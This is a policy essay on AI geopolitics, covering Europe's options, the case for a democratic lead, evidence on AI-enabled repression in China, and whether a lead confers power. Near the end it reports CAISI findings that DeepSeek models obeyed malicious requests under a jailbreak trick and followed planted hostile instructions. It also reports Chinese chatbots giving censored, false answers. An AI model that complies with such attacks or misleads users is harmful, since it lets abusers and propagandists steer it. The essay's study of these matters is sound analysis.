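Anyone who relies on American laboratories gets a new capability only when those laboratories choose to share it, as with Claude Mythos Preview. Supporters of a joint European laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the physics centre near Geneva, want to pool enough money and talent to build a European frontier model and end this dependence. The EU has taken only small steps in that direction, such as RAISE, a €107 million pilot that supports AI in science and began in November 2025.

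A frontier model soon becomes outdated, so Europe would have to pay for a new one every few months for as long as the contest lasts. Governments that need more than a year to organise a tender for data centres would also find it hard to run a laboratory at that speed. A more modest aim is to stay about a year behind the frontier with open-weight models, using published methods and cheaper data as Chinese laboratories do. That would protect Europe against being cut off, but it would not provide early access to a dangerous new capability.

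**Specialising in industry** is now close to the Commission's position. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in September 2026 that Europe does not need to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it. She wants companies to build specialised models from Europe's high-quality industrial data. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, also argued for putting less effort into frontier models. He chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which sells industrial software and would benefit from that shift.

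The plan fits Europe's strengths, and falling prices for good models help any company that uses them. But a supplier of models can raise its prices or enter its customers' business. Europe also has competition in industry from China, which is also strong in industrial robots and the data they produce.

No company can expand the production of advanced AI chips without ASML's machines, and few American companies want to lose the European market. Europe could, in principle, use both to bargain for chips, early access to models or a say in safety rules.

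The threat would be hard to carry out. The Dutch government issues the export licences, so the EU cannot act without it. ASML develops the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, which gives the American government leverage over the company. Machines already delivered would keep working for some time, while Europe would quickly feel the loss of new chips or cloud services. So far the United States has used ASML more successfully than Europe has, by getting the Dutch to block sales to China. Market access is easier to use as leverage because European law already sets conditions for every seller, but the American government has been pressing the EU to weaken those rules.

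Europe could join the American-led coalition of democracies that some American companies and officials propose. It would offer ASML's cooperation and access to the European market in exchange for reliable access to American chips and models. This is the fastest and cheapest way for Europe to get frontier AI, and it would help the side whose political system is closer to Europe's own.

The United States, which the V-Dem researchers no longer class as a liberal democracy, could change the coalition's terms later. An ally with no models or cloud services of its own would then have little to fall back on. European data centres and downloadable models are worth having even inside the coalition, because they would keep hospitals and ministries running if a future American president withdrew American models and cloud services.

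## The argument that an authoritarian lead would be dangerous

People who want a coalition of democracies to lead in AI fear what an authoritarian government would do with the most capable systems. They put the case in different ways, but the full argument has five premises:

1. An authoritarian state could take the lead in AI or share it.
2. Powerful AI would let such a state repress its own people more completely and for longer.
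3. A state with a lead in AI could turn it into power over other states.
4. An authoritarian state would use that power worse than a democracy would.
5. Efforts by democracies to stay ahead reduce the total danger.

Supporters conclude that democracies should secure the lead. Someone can accept the first four premises and still reject this conclusion, because the total danger includes war and loss of control as well as tyranny. They might think, for example, that racing makes every laboratory careless.

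Premise 1 rests on the capability gap and the supply of chips. China lags by about seven months, so it already comes close to sharing the lead. Its shortage of advanced chips makes it much less likely to take the lead, unless someone steals an American model's weights. Some supporters think a shared lead is bad enough. In the more pessimistic of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, roughly as they are now. Anthropic considers that future worse than the present because it expects models to be far more capable by then and China to put them to use faster than the democracies do.

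Premise 2 does not by itself show that democracies need a lead, because a government can spy on its own citizens with older models. If China trailed by two years, it would get the same tools of repression two years later. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei accepts that a balance of power would not protect people who live under an autocracy, because each bloc could still repress its own population. He argues that democracies with a dominant position in AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. That argument relies on premise 3 again, since a lead would have to give democracies the same power over China that it would give China over them.

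### From American predominance to "whoever wins AI wins"

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress and the president, made an influential early version of this argument. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that American technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War, and that China could become the world leader in AI within a decade. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* quotes both warnings and criticises the report for feeding a contest for supremacy. The commission also thought the United States could not counter authoritarian rivals alone, and the report's chapter *A Favorable International Technology Order* sets out a plan for working with like-minded countries.

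In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could be as decisive as American technology was against Iraq in 1991. If progress became fast enough, a lead of a few months might suffice. Lock-in, the risk that a dictatorship becomes permanent, was also central to his argument. He reasoned that past dictators needed soldiers and police officers, who could refuse orders or join a revolt, but a ruler with an obedient robot army would not need them.

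Aschenbrenner prefers democracies because, he says, he does not know which values are right and therefore trusts systems that let people experiment and correct their mistakes. On this view, a democratic government can be the safer holder of a lead without being especially kind or wise, as long as its citizens can still remove it.

His forecast of how China would catch up has been less accurate. He expected electricity to limit the largest training clusters more than chips would, and thought China could make good enough chips with its older manufacturing process. Two years later, chips are the main constraint on Chinese laboratories.

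Four months after Aschenbrenner's essay, Amodei proposed an "entente" in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, keep chips from its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. It would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, and eventually even its adversaries would do better to stop competing and accept the same offer. Amodei's best case is an "eternal 1991", in which democracies permanently hold the position they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. He saw no reason to believe that AI would favour democracy unless people worked to make it do so. The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the strategy, observed that it was gaining support among security officials, AI safety researchers and technology companies in the United States and allied countries.

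In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed a more open coalition than he had before. It would admit countries that are not natural allies if they meet its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. He also made the military claim more starkly, comparing a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War. Three years is at least four times the present gap between American and Chinese models, so neither country has the lead he describes.

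OpenAI has used the argument mostly to support specific requests. In July 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in the Washington Post that the world had to choose between a democratic and an authoritarian vision of AI, and called for more American data centres and power plants. In March 2025 the company told the White House that American developers needed the freedom to train on copyrighted material, because Chinese developers would use it anyway. Two months later it launched OpenAI for Countries, which helps foreign governments build data centres for what it calls democratic AI.

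The Trump administration talks more about winning. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It compares the contest to the space race and describes its goal as "global dominance". In March 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the leading nation in AI would also be the leading military power, according to National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy*. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins."

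### Tyranny or American decline

Some of these people mainly fear tyranny. They make a moral argument against AI-powered repression and lock-in wherever they occur, which depends on all five premises. Others mainly fear a loss of American power and argue from national interest that the United States should remain the strongest state. Their argument does not depend on premises 2 and 4, because a rival that treated its own citizens well could still end American primacy. It depends only on the claims that a rival could catch up, that a lead brings power, and that racing leaves the United States safer than holding back.

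Trump's slogan is a blunt form of premise 3, and a Chinese leader could say the same thing. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies thinks China's leaders see AI as a race and as a way to increase their power, according to MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet*.

The two versions can lead to different policies:

| Case | Moral version | National-interest version |
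|---|---|---|
| A French laboratory overtakes the American ones | Acceptable | A loss for the United States |
| China becomes a democracy and then takes the lead | Most of the objection disappears | The objection remains |
| US agencies want AI to monitor Americans' opinions | Forbid it | No objection follows from the argument |
| A friendly autocracy wants advanced chips | Refuse, or set strict conditions | Sell, if this keeps the buyer out of China's orbit |
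| China wants somewhat older chips | Refuse | Sell only if China stays dependent on American technology |

The last case arose when the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. A supporter of American primacy could defend the decision with Jensen Huang's argument for keeping Chinese developers on American technology. Amodei compares such reasoning to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He objects to a powerful Chinese AI industry, whoever supplies it, because he worries about what the CCP would do with it.

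Supporters of the argument also disagree about how fast to develop AI. In September 2026, the day after Amodei called for pacing, Trump played down the need for checks on AI and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Amodei and Aschenbrenner value a lead partly because it gives democracies time to make AI safe. If the United States never slows down, it keeps its lead but loses that benefit.

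Most supporters mix the two versions. Anthropic writes about democracies throughout its paper but also asks Washington to promote exports of American AI. The White House wants an "enduring global alliance" built on American systems, hardware and standards. European governments have reason to care which version prevails, because an alliance based on American technology mainly requires partners to keep buying it, whereas one based on shared democratic principles would bind the United States as well as its partners.

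### Which autocracies?

Most of the world's autocracies have no prospect of leading in AI. Amodei looks for governments and organisations with access to powerful AI, political power to begin with, or a record of repression. Amodei then ranks the threats, starting with the most serious:

1. the CCP
2. democracies that are competitive in AI
3. non-democratic countries with large data centres
4. AI companies, including his own

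Amodei ranks democracies second, behind China but ahead of every other autocracy. He argues that because AI tools need very few people to operate them, a government could use them to get around the safeguards that normally prevent it from turning its army and intelligence services on its own citizens. He adds that some democracies are already letting those safeguards erode. He would therefore give democracies AI for defence but forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home.

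Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. His ranking shows that his view is more complicated. But the magazine has a point about timing. Anthropic already supplies the American military and intelligence services, while in June 2026 Amodei was still proposing some of the laws that would restrain them.

China is the first concern because no other authoritarian state combines strong AI laboratories with a large economy, a powerful military and an existing system of high-tech surveillance. According to Anthropic, it is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled laboratories trying to reach the frontier. Other autocracies would have to rent, buy, download or steal the kind of AI that China can build itself.

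**Russia** is ambitious in AI. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in it would rule the world. But Russia has no factory that can make advanced AI chips, and Western sanctions have prevented it from buying them openly since 2022. Its technology companies have much less money than American or Chinese ones, and many of its programmers left after the invasion of Ukraine. Sberbank and Yandex develop their own language models, but some Russian companies have built theirs on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

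Russia could still do a great deal of harm with models developed elsewhere. It has experienced hackers and years of practice with drones in Ukraine, and it can download Chinese open-weight models. An American lead over China would do little to prevent this if models a few months behind the frontier remained free to download. Russia is therefore a reason to worry about the spread of capable models, rather than about a Russian lead.

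The **Gulf states** have the money and energy that Russia's AI companies lack, and they have been able to get American chips. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. At the efficiency of OpenAI's chips in 2025, that could power about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, compared with ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million for all of China. Plans of this size often shrink or take longer than announced, but even a fifth of the planned capacity would be a large share of the compute outside the United States and China.

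Hosting gives a Gulf government revenue, fast local access to AI services and some influence over American companies that come to depend on its electricity, but it does not give it a frontier laboratory. Amodei worries that a host could seize a data centre and use the models running there. The host would need the models' weights as well as the buildings, and it could no longer count on American spare parts or new chips. A seizure might therefore give it a great deal of computing power for a year or two without keeping it at the frontier for long.

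Amodei also acknowledges that large data centres in the Gulf could help companies from democracies compete with China, and he thinks they pose little risk unless they are very large. He still advises caution about building in countries where courts and other institutions offer weak protection.

### Who gains from the argument

Many of the people who make this argument would profit from the policies it supports. Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) notes that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the 2021 commission, and that its members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy of Amazon. Schmidt called for more investment and for the military to adopt AI fully. In 2022 Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon won shares of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Aschenbrenner later founded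 an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to a course page at Aalborg University. Anthropic would gain from the restrictions it recommends on its Chinese competitors.

Politicians benefit too, since a foreign rival is a convenient reason to reject regulation or to subsidise industry at home. Those who reject the argument also stand to gain. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, and China's government, whose foreign ministry complains about "narratives of threat", wants the export controls lifted.

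Someone's interest in making an argument does not show that its premises are false. Huawei's chip output, for example, is the same whether Anthropic or Nvidia cites it. Interests matter more when readers have to take a company's word for something, such as how many fraudulent accounts it has found or what its unreleased models can do. They also affect which arguments people hear most often, because large companies can pay for more policy papers and lobbyists than most of their critics.

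One test of whether supporters believe the argument is whether they act on it when doing so costs them money. Amodei lists AI companies among the threats and supports laws that would let the government block models from his own company, Anthropic. But Anthropic took investment from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in 2025. OpenAI's first partner in its programme for democratic AI was the United Arab Emirates, which V-Dem classifies as a closed autocracy.

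## Whether AI makes authoritarian rule stronger and longer lasting

According to the best available study, areas of China where police bought facial recognition in the 2010s afterwards had less unrest than they would otherwise have had. This supports part of the second premise, that powerful AI would let an authoritarian state repress its people more completely and for longer. The evidence is much stronger that AI makes repression more complete than that it makes it last longer. Nobody has shown that AI kept a government in power that would otherwise have fallen, and the claim that it could make a dictatorship permanent is about systems that don't exist yet.

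### The people a ruler depends on

Dictators need soldiers, police officers, censors and informants, and any of them can refuse. In August 2024 Bangladesh's army decided not to fire on crowds to enforce a curfew, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled the country the next day. A single refusal does not always stop a crackdown. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the Party found other commanders to do it.

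Watching people also takes a lot of labour. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants, or roughly one employee or informant for every 60 inhabitants. At that rate China would need more than 23 million such people.

Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic argues that powerful AI may remove this dependence on human enforcers. That depends on whether rulers use AI to assist officers or to replace them. Software that helps one officer do the work of ten means a ruler needs fewer officers, but those officers can still refuse orders. Rulers avoid the risk of refusal only where AI systems can act without an officer.

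AI would shrink the group whose loyalty a ruler needs, which would make the group easier to watch and to pay well. But even a ruler with robot police would depend on the people who maintain and command the robots. An engineer who could turn the whole force against the ruler would be as dangerous as a disloyal general.

### Surveillance and policing

In Xinjiang, in western China, the state has used software to help decide whom to detain. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and sends officers the names of people to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app for this system in 2019 and found that it treated using too much electricity, avoiding the neighbours or leaving home by the back door as suspicious.

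According to a police bulletin leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

The platform did not reduce the number of people the state needed. Officials typed in much of its data by hand, and Human Rights Watch thought its rules were fairly simple. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 90,000 police and security jobs that Xinjiang advertised in one year around the same time. Anthropic says that technology enabled repression there on a scale humans alone could not have achieved. That is plausible for choosing whom to detain, but the campaign as a whole needed many new enforcers.

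Evidence from the rest of China shows more clearly what the technology itself adds. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched almost three million Chinese government contracts with 9,267 news reports of protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. It first tested whether unrest leads police to buy facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, security agencies bought 0.20 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. The effect was 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations when the analysis used only unrest that could be attributed to the weather.

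It is harder to tell whether the technology works, because police buy most of it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of unrest. The team therefore looked at weather that makes protest more likely when there is already unrest elsewhere in China, and asked whether it had less effect in places with more facial recognition. In simplified form, their equation is:

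unrest = β₁ × AI + β₂ × weather + β₃ × (weather × AI)

AI is the stock of facial recognition that the local police had already bought, and all quantities are in standard deviations from the average. The estimate for β₂ is 0.92, so weather one standard deviation more favourable to protest raises unrest by 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock. The estimate for β₃ is −0.23, so the same weather raises unrest by only 0.69, a quarter less, in a prefecture with a stock one standard deviation above average. The reduction was at least half where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Cameras without facial recognition had no such effect, and neither did facial recognition bought by other public bodies such as hospitals and schools.

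The study also shows that police departments hired fewer people a year after buying the technology, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. AI therefore replaced some patrol officers, unlike in Xinjiang, where the state was building up its forces for mass detention.

The basic estimate of β₃ is barely distinguishable from zero, though it becomes more clearly so with some of the controls for local conditions. The study relies on news reports, so censorship could hide some unrest, although the team argues that Chinese censors mostly leave local incidents alone. A drop in local unrest also doesn't establish that a regime will last longer. Beraja and colleagues say that China does not owe its political stability primarily to AI.

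More recent systems use language models. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes AI at every stage of Chinese criminal justice, from policing to courts and prisons. Beijing is pressing courts to use AI to recommend judgments and sentences as well as for paperwork. The state is also developing models that monitor text, audio and video in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and is already testing some of them. The report draws on procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements, which are better evidence of what agencies want and buy than of how well the systems work. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against dictatorships, funded the report.

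The next step would be a model that reads everything people write. China already has enough computing power for this. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled about 85 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in 30 days, or about 2,800 tokens (2,000 words) a day for each of a billion people. A model that uses 20 billion parameters at a time needs about 40 billion calculations per token. Fewer than 5,000 H100s running at 30% of their rated speed could process text at that rate, which is under 0.2% of ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute available to Chinese companies.

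Acting on the results would be much harder. If the model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, police would have a million innocent people a day to investigate. A government that doesn't mind punishing the innocent can detain many of them instead, as in Xinjiang, but that takes guards and prisons.

### Surveillance exports

Facial-recognition companies also gained from Chinese repression. Within two years of winning a first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software than it otherwise would have and was three times as likely to start exporting.

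*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,636 surveillance AI export deals between 2008 and 2021, including 250 by China and 215 by the United States. About half of China's deals were with mature democracies. But after allowing for trade in other advanced technologies, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The study found no such pattern in American sales.

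The timing of purchases suggests that some buyers wanted surveillance AI to deal with unrest. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, the country was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy the technology from China that year. Unrest did not make mature democracies more likely to buy it, nor did unrest increase purchases from the United States.

The trade data do not establish Anthropic's claim that these exports have helped autocrats stifle dissent more effectively. Elections became less free in countries that bought a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, but the researchers think that a government's decision to tighten control may explain both the purchases and the decline. Purchases from the United States during unrest were associated with a similar, though less certain, decline.

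One of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought the most during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. With so few countries, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in five even if the purchases had no effect. The study therefore shows which governments want the technology, but not how much longer it keeps them in power.

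### Censorship and the politics of Chinese models

AI now does much of China's online censorship. It scans huge numbers of posts and deletes banned material within seconds. But Ryan and colleagues found more than 100 job advertisements for human reviewers, who supply the cultural and political judgment that the software lacks. Chinese law requires every platform to police its own content, so Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell their censorship systems to smaller companies.

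The state also regulates what chatbots learn. A 2025 national standard tells developers to reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal or undesirable". They must also check at least 4,000 items from each collection by hand, and 96% of those must pass. The finished model is then tested with questions from a bank of at least 2,000, covering 31 kinds of risk.

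CAISI compared models' answers with the CCP's talking points. Kimi K2 Thinking, a 2025 Moonshot model, agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so its censorship seems aimed mainly at readers of Chinese. In an earlier CAISI test, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

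CAISI is not a neutral judge. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had called for tests of how closely Chinese models follow state narratives, and CAISI's report described the models as "adversary AI" (South China Morning Post, *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*). But academic work has found similar results. Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of the time and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, compared with less than 3% for OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama.

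A censored chatbot is more useful to a government than a blocked web page because it can give fluent false answers. Users who are refused an answer at least learn that the topic is off limits, but those given a false one get no such warning, and few will check it. This matters more as people begin to use chatbots in place of search engines.

Chinese models may also carry this bias abroad. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek hides key facts about Estonian security and inserts Chinese propaganda, according to the Washington think tank CEPA. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line. However, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for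 Uyghurs, while a model distilled from it said China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

Both findings can be right. Distillation passes on the answers a developer collects, so a developer who collects mostly code and mathematics may pass on little propaganda. Someone who only adapts the original model to a new task, however, keeps most of what it learned. The Party's influence over an open-weight model therefore depends a lot on what other people do with it after release.

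### Personalised propaganda and autonomous weapons

Governments already use AI to write propaganda, but there is little evidence that tailoring it to each reader makes much difference. Documents that Vanderbilt University researchers published in 2025 suggest that the Chinese company GoLaxy built profiles of people in Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United States for targeted influence campaigns. The company disputes this.

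In experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with AI changed political opinions. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered far less than training the model to persuade and having it present many factual claims. But the participants could read anything else they liked. In a country where the government controls the news, the search results and the chatbot, the effect could be larger or last longer.

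Autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets, would change a ruler's position most, because they would replace soldiers who can refuse to shoot. No government is known to have used them against its own crowds. Chinese police have tested patrol robots. Drones in Ukraine can follow a target on their own in the last part of an attack, but people still launch, repair and resupply them. An autonomous force that could hold a hostile city for months would need factories, spare parts and far more reliable machines.

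### Could a dictatorship become permanent?

The argument that AI could lock in authoritarian rule starts from how dictatorships have ended in the past. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008.

| How the leader fell | Leaders | What AI would have to do to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | Watch ministers and generals, or replace the troops they command |
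| Popular uprising | 32 | Find organisers early, or break up crowds without soldiers |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | The same, and shape public opinion |
| Assassination | 20 | Detect plots |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | Match the military power of other states |

Most of the evidence on AI and repression is about popular protest, which brought down about a fifth of these leaders, while insiders brought down two-thirds. Rulers can also use surveillance to watch their generals, and plotters have fewer opportunities when there are fewer protests, but no study has measured whether AI prevents coups. Removing a leader also doesn't necessarily end the regime, since one general often replaces another.

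The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession is the weak point of the harshest regimes. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), he points out that the Soviet Union and China became milder after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors did not share their zeal. Technology that extended leaders' lives or helped them pick loyal successors could prevent this. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. His estimate fell to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not decline, and rose to 25% if only one remained. The estimates vary this much because he thinks other countries undermine totalitarian rule. People can flee to them, and their prosperity shows citizens and officials that there is a better way to live.

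In "AGI and Lock-in" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how AI could deal with succession and the other causes of collapse. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work humans do:

1. The ruler's goals are stored in an AI system, with copies in many places that correct each other's errors. The goals outlive the ruler, so there is no succession crisis.
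2. Copies of the system run the ministries, the police and the army. They have no ambitions of their own, so the elite cannot split.
3. Machines do the work and the fighting. The population can no longer bring down the government by striking, and there are no soldiers to win over.

Finnveden and his co-authors argue that such a regime could last for millions of years, but only if it had AI that reliably pursued the goals it was given. Developers cannot yet guarantee that, and a small error in the goals would be locked in too. The regime would also need enough power to fend off every outside enemy. Finnveden and his co-authors imagine most of the world's economic and military powers setting up such an institution together, and China alone is far from having that much power.

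The transition would be dangerous for the ruler as well. Whoever controlled the system at the handover would control the country permanently, so every faction would have a much stronger reason to attempt a coup beforehand.

### Why AI could weaken a dictatorship

People who fear their government hide what they think, and officials report what their superiors want to hear. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in "Spirals of Delusion" (2022) that AI can make this problem worse. If local officials report that an unpopular policy is working, a model trained on their reports can predict that expanding the policy will work even better, and the ruler can mistake that prediction for independent confirmation. Democracies also train models on bad data, but a free press and lost elections eventually expose some of the mistakes.

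China's zero-Covid policy shows that leaders cannot learn everything they need to know from surveillance. The state tracked people's movements through their phones, yet protests broke out in many cities in November 2022, and within weeks the government dropped most of its restrictions. After the protests, police used phone data to find people who had taken part.

The information problem is worst for opinions. Phone locations, purchases and calls are much harder to fake, so AI could give a government better information about behaviour even while the government misreads public opinion. A ruler who is badly wrong about the economy can still know whom to arrest. Farrell, Newman and Wallace therefore have a good argument that AI could lead dictators into serious mistakes, but a weaker one that it would loosen their control.

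The models are also hard for a government to control. Anthropic reports that CAISI found DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. In another CAISI test, DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as American ones to follow hostile instructions planted in the material it was working on. A dissident could exploit the same weakness in a police system that reads people's messages. But police can restrict access to their own system and check its decisions, which is much easier than controlling a public chatbot.

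Citizens can use AI against the state as well. An open-weight model on a private computer can translate foreign news, rewrite a post so that its style does not identify the author, or help someone get around a firewall. But it cannot hide a face from a camera, and the police can punish people for having the software. The state has more chips and data, and it can force companies to hand over what they know about their users. In China, at least, AI probably still favours the government.

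### What a world lead would add

China did not need to lead in AI to repress people at home. Before 2020, its police bought the facial recognition systems covered in Beraja's study, and the Xinjiang platform was in use by 2017. The Communist Party has ruled since 1949, so a lag of seven or eight months in AI matters little to it.

Some tools of repression don't depend on progress at the frontier. According to Ryan and colleagues, DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle minority languages too poorly to monitor them well, because companies have little to gain from such small markets. The Chinese state is paying for models that handle these languages better, and an American lead in coding or mathematics won't stop that.

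Export controls could slow the most demanding uses, such as analysing live video from hundreds of millions of cameras, which takes far more compute than reading text. But if chips are scarce, a government can supply its police before businesses, so the controls would hurt Chinese companies long before they hurt the security services.

A lead would make more difference to people outside China's reach. The first government with a model that could find new security flaws in phones could read the messages of exiles and foreign journalists until manufacturers fixed the flaws. If Chinese companies were the first to offer reliable autonomous policing, other autocracies could buy it before anyone had found a defence. A temporary lead would be enough in either case, since a network of dissidents might be exposed within a few months.

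The largest effect would be on the countries that now give refuge to exiles, publish uncensored news and show people under autocracies another way to live. If a lead in AI let China dominate those countries, it would remove the outside checks that Caplan relies on and bring the conditions for lock-in much closer. That depends on whether a country can turn such a lead into power over other states.

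## Whether a lead in AI can be turned into power over other states

A lead of a few months in AI could give a state a real advantage in hacking and espionage. Power over all other states would require a much longer lead or much faster progress, and public measurements don't yet show either. People who defend the third premise, that a state could turn a lead in AI into power over other states, often treat these two claims as one.

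In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages large enough for their holder to dominate the world completely. A valuable lead can fall far short of that. The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 to August 1949, yet in that time the Soviet Union took control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. In mid-1948 the Americans had only about 50 bombs, and using them would have meant another world war. An advantage is decisive only if its holder can use it on a large enough scale, with consequences it will accept, before other states copy or counter it.

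### The strong claim

The argument that a lead in AI could become decisive depends on recursive self-improvement:

1. AI systems take over more and more of the research that produces better AI systems.
2. Whoever has the best systems then improves them fastest, so the leader pulls away.
3. The leader runs millions of copies of its best system and puts them to work on weapons, strategy, intelligence and industry.
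4. Its armed forces and economy get so far ahead that other states cannot resist its demands.

For the third step, Amodei imagines a data centre with 100 million AI "geniuses", with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone production, weapons research and intelligence. This is the basis for his comparison of a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

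GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so comparing them gives a rough test of how much a three-year lead matters. An army with Fable 5 could find more flaws in an enemy's software than an army with only GPT-4, and its staff would work faster, but the newer model would not by itself give the army better tanks or missiles. The Marines would win because of their rifles, ships and aircraft, which took centuries of invention and a huge industry to produce. Amodei is writing about future systems, so this comparison does not refute him. But AI would have to advance much faster than it has so far, and speed up manufacturing too, before a three-year lead could make that much difference.

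### A Chinese Mythos six months early

If a Chinese laboratory had built a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview in October 2025, six months before Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners, Chinese intelligence agencies could have used the Chinese model before any American company had anything similar.

A hacker has to find a weakness in a program and then build an exploit, the input that turns the weakness into control of the machine. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit building. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of that trend.

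Epoch is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding weaknesses. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme for defenders, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million of free use, so the extra searching could explain much of the rise. The model found only one minor flaw in curl, which had been heavily audited and already scanned by other AI tools. The Chinese agencies would therefore have gained most from the model's ability to build exploits. They could have turned known flaws into working attacks and used them against many targets at once, before those targets installed the fixes.

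The model could also have done much of the work of a hacking team. AISI, Britain's testing agency, found that Mythos Preview could independently carry out attacks that would take professionals days. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a later version was the first model to complete both of the agency's simulated networks. It succeeded in three of ten attempts on the network that no model had completed before.

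Events after April 2026 give some idea of how long the advantage would have lasted. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Beijing company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back its weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic has an interest in making Chinese open-weight models look dangerous, but the American standards agency NIST, which includes CAISI, also put GLM-5.3 only about four months behind the leading American systems.

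The Chinese model was weaker at carrying out complete operations. The security firm Irregular found that the model finished three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra finished nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Even so, a follower needed less than five months to get close to Mythos Preview on one important skill. American laboratories have more compute, so they would probably not have taken longer.

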